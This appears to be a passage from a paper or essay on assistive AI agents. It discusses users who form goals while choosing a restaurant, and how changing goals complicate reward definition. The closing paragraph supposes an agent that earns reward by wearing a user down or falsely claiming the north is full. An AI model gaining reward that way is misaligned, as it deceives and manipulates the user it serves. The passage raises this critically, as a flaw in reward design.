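Some users have no settled goal for the agent to find. A diner who asks for "somewhere nice" may discover what she wants only when she sees a few menus. If the agent asks whether she would like Thai food, her answer may be little better than a guess. With $e=0.5$, the earlier calculation gives 0.1 for asking and 0.2 for acting, so the agent should book without asking. That is a poor conclusion if she would have chosen well after looking at the menus. The calculation counts what the agent could learn from her but leaves out what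 she could learn herself. Training with a goal written in advance gives an agent little practice at helping someone decide.

Goals that can change also make the reward harder to define. In *NOPA*'s formula, the next goal can depend on the helper's action, so an agent can influence what its user wants as well as respond to it. Suppose our diner wants the north at first, but the agent finds a table only in the south and she agrees to it. Checked against her original goal, this result scores 0, even if she was glad to hear about the alternative. If the check uses her final goal instead, the agent scores 1, even if it wore her down or falsely told her that the north was full.
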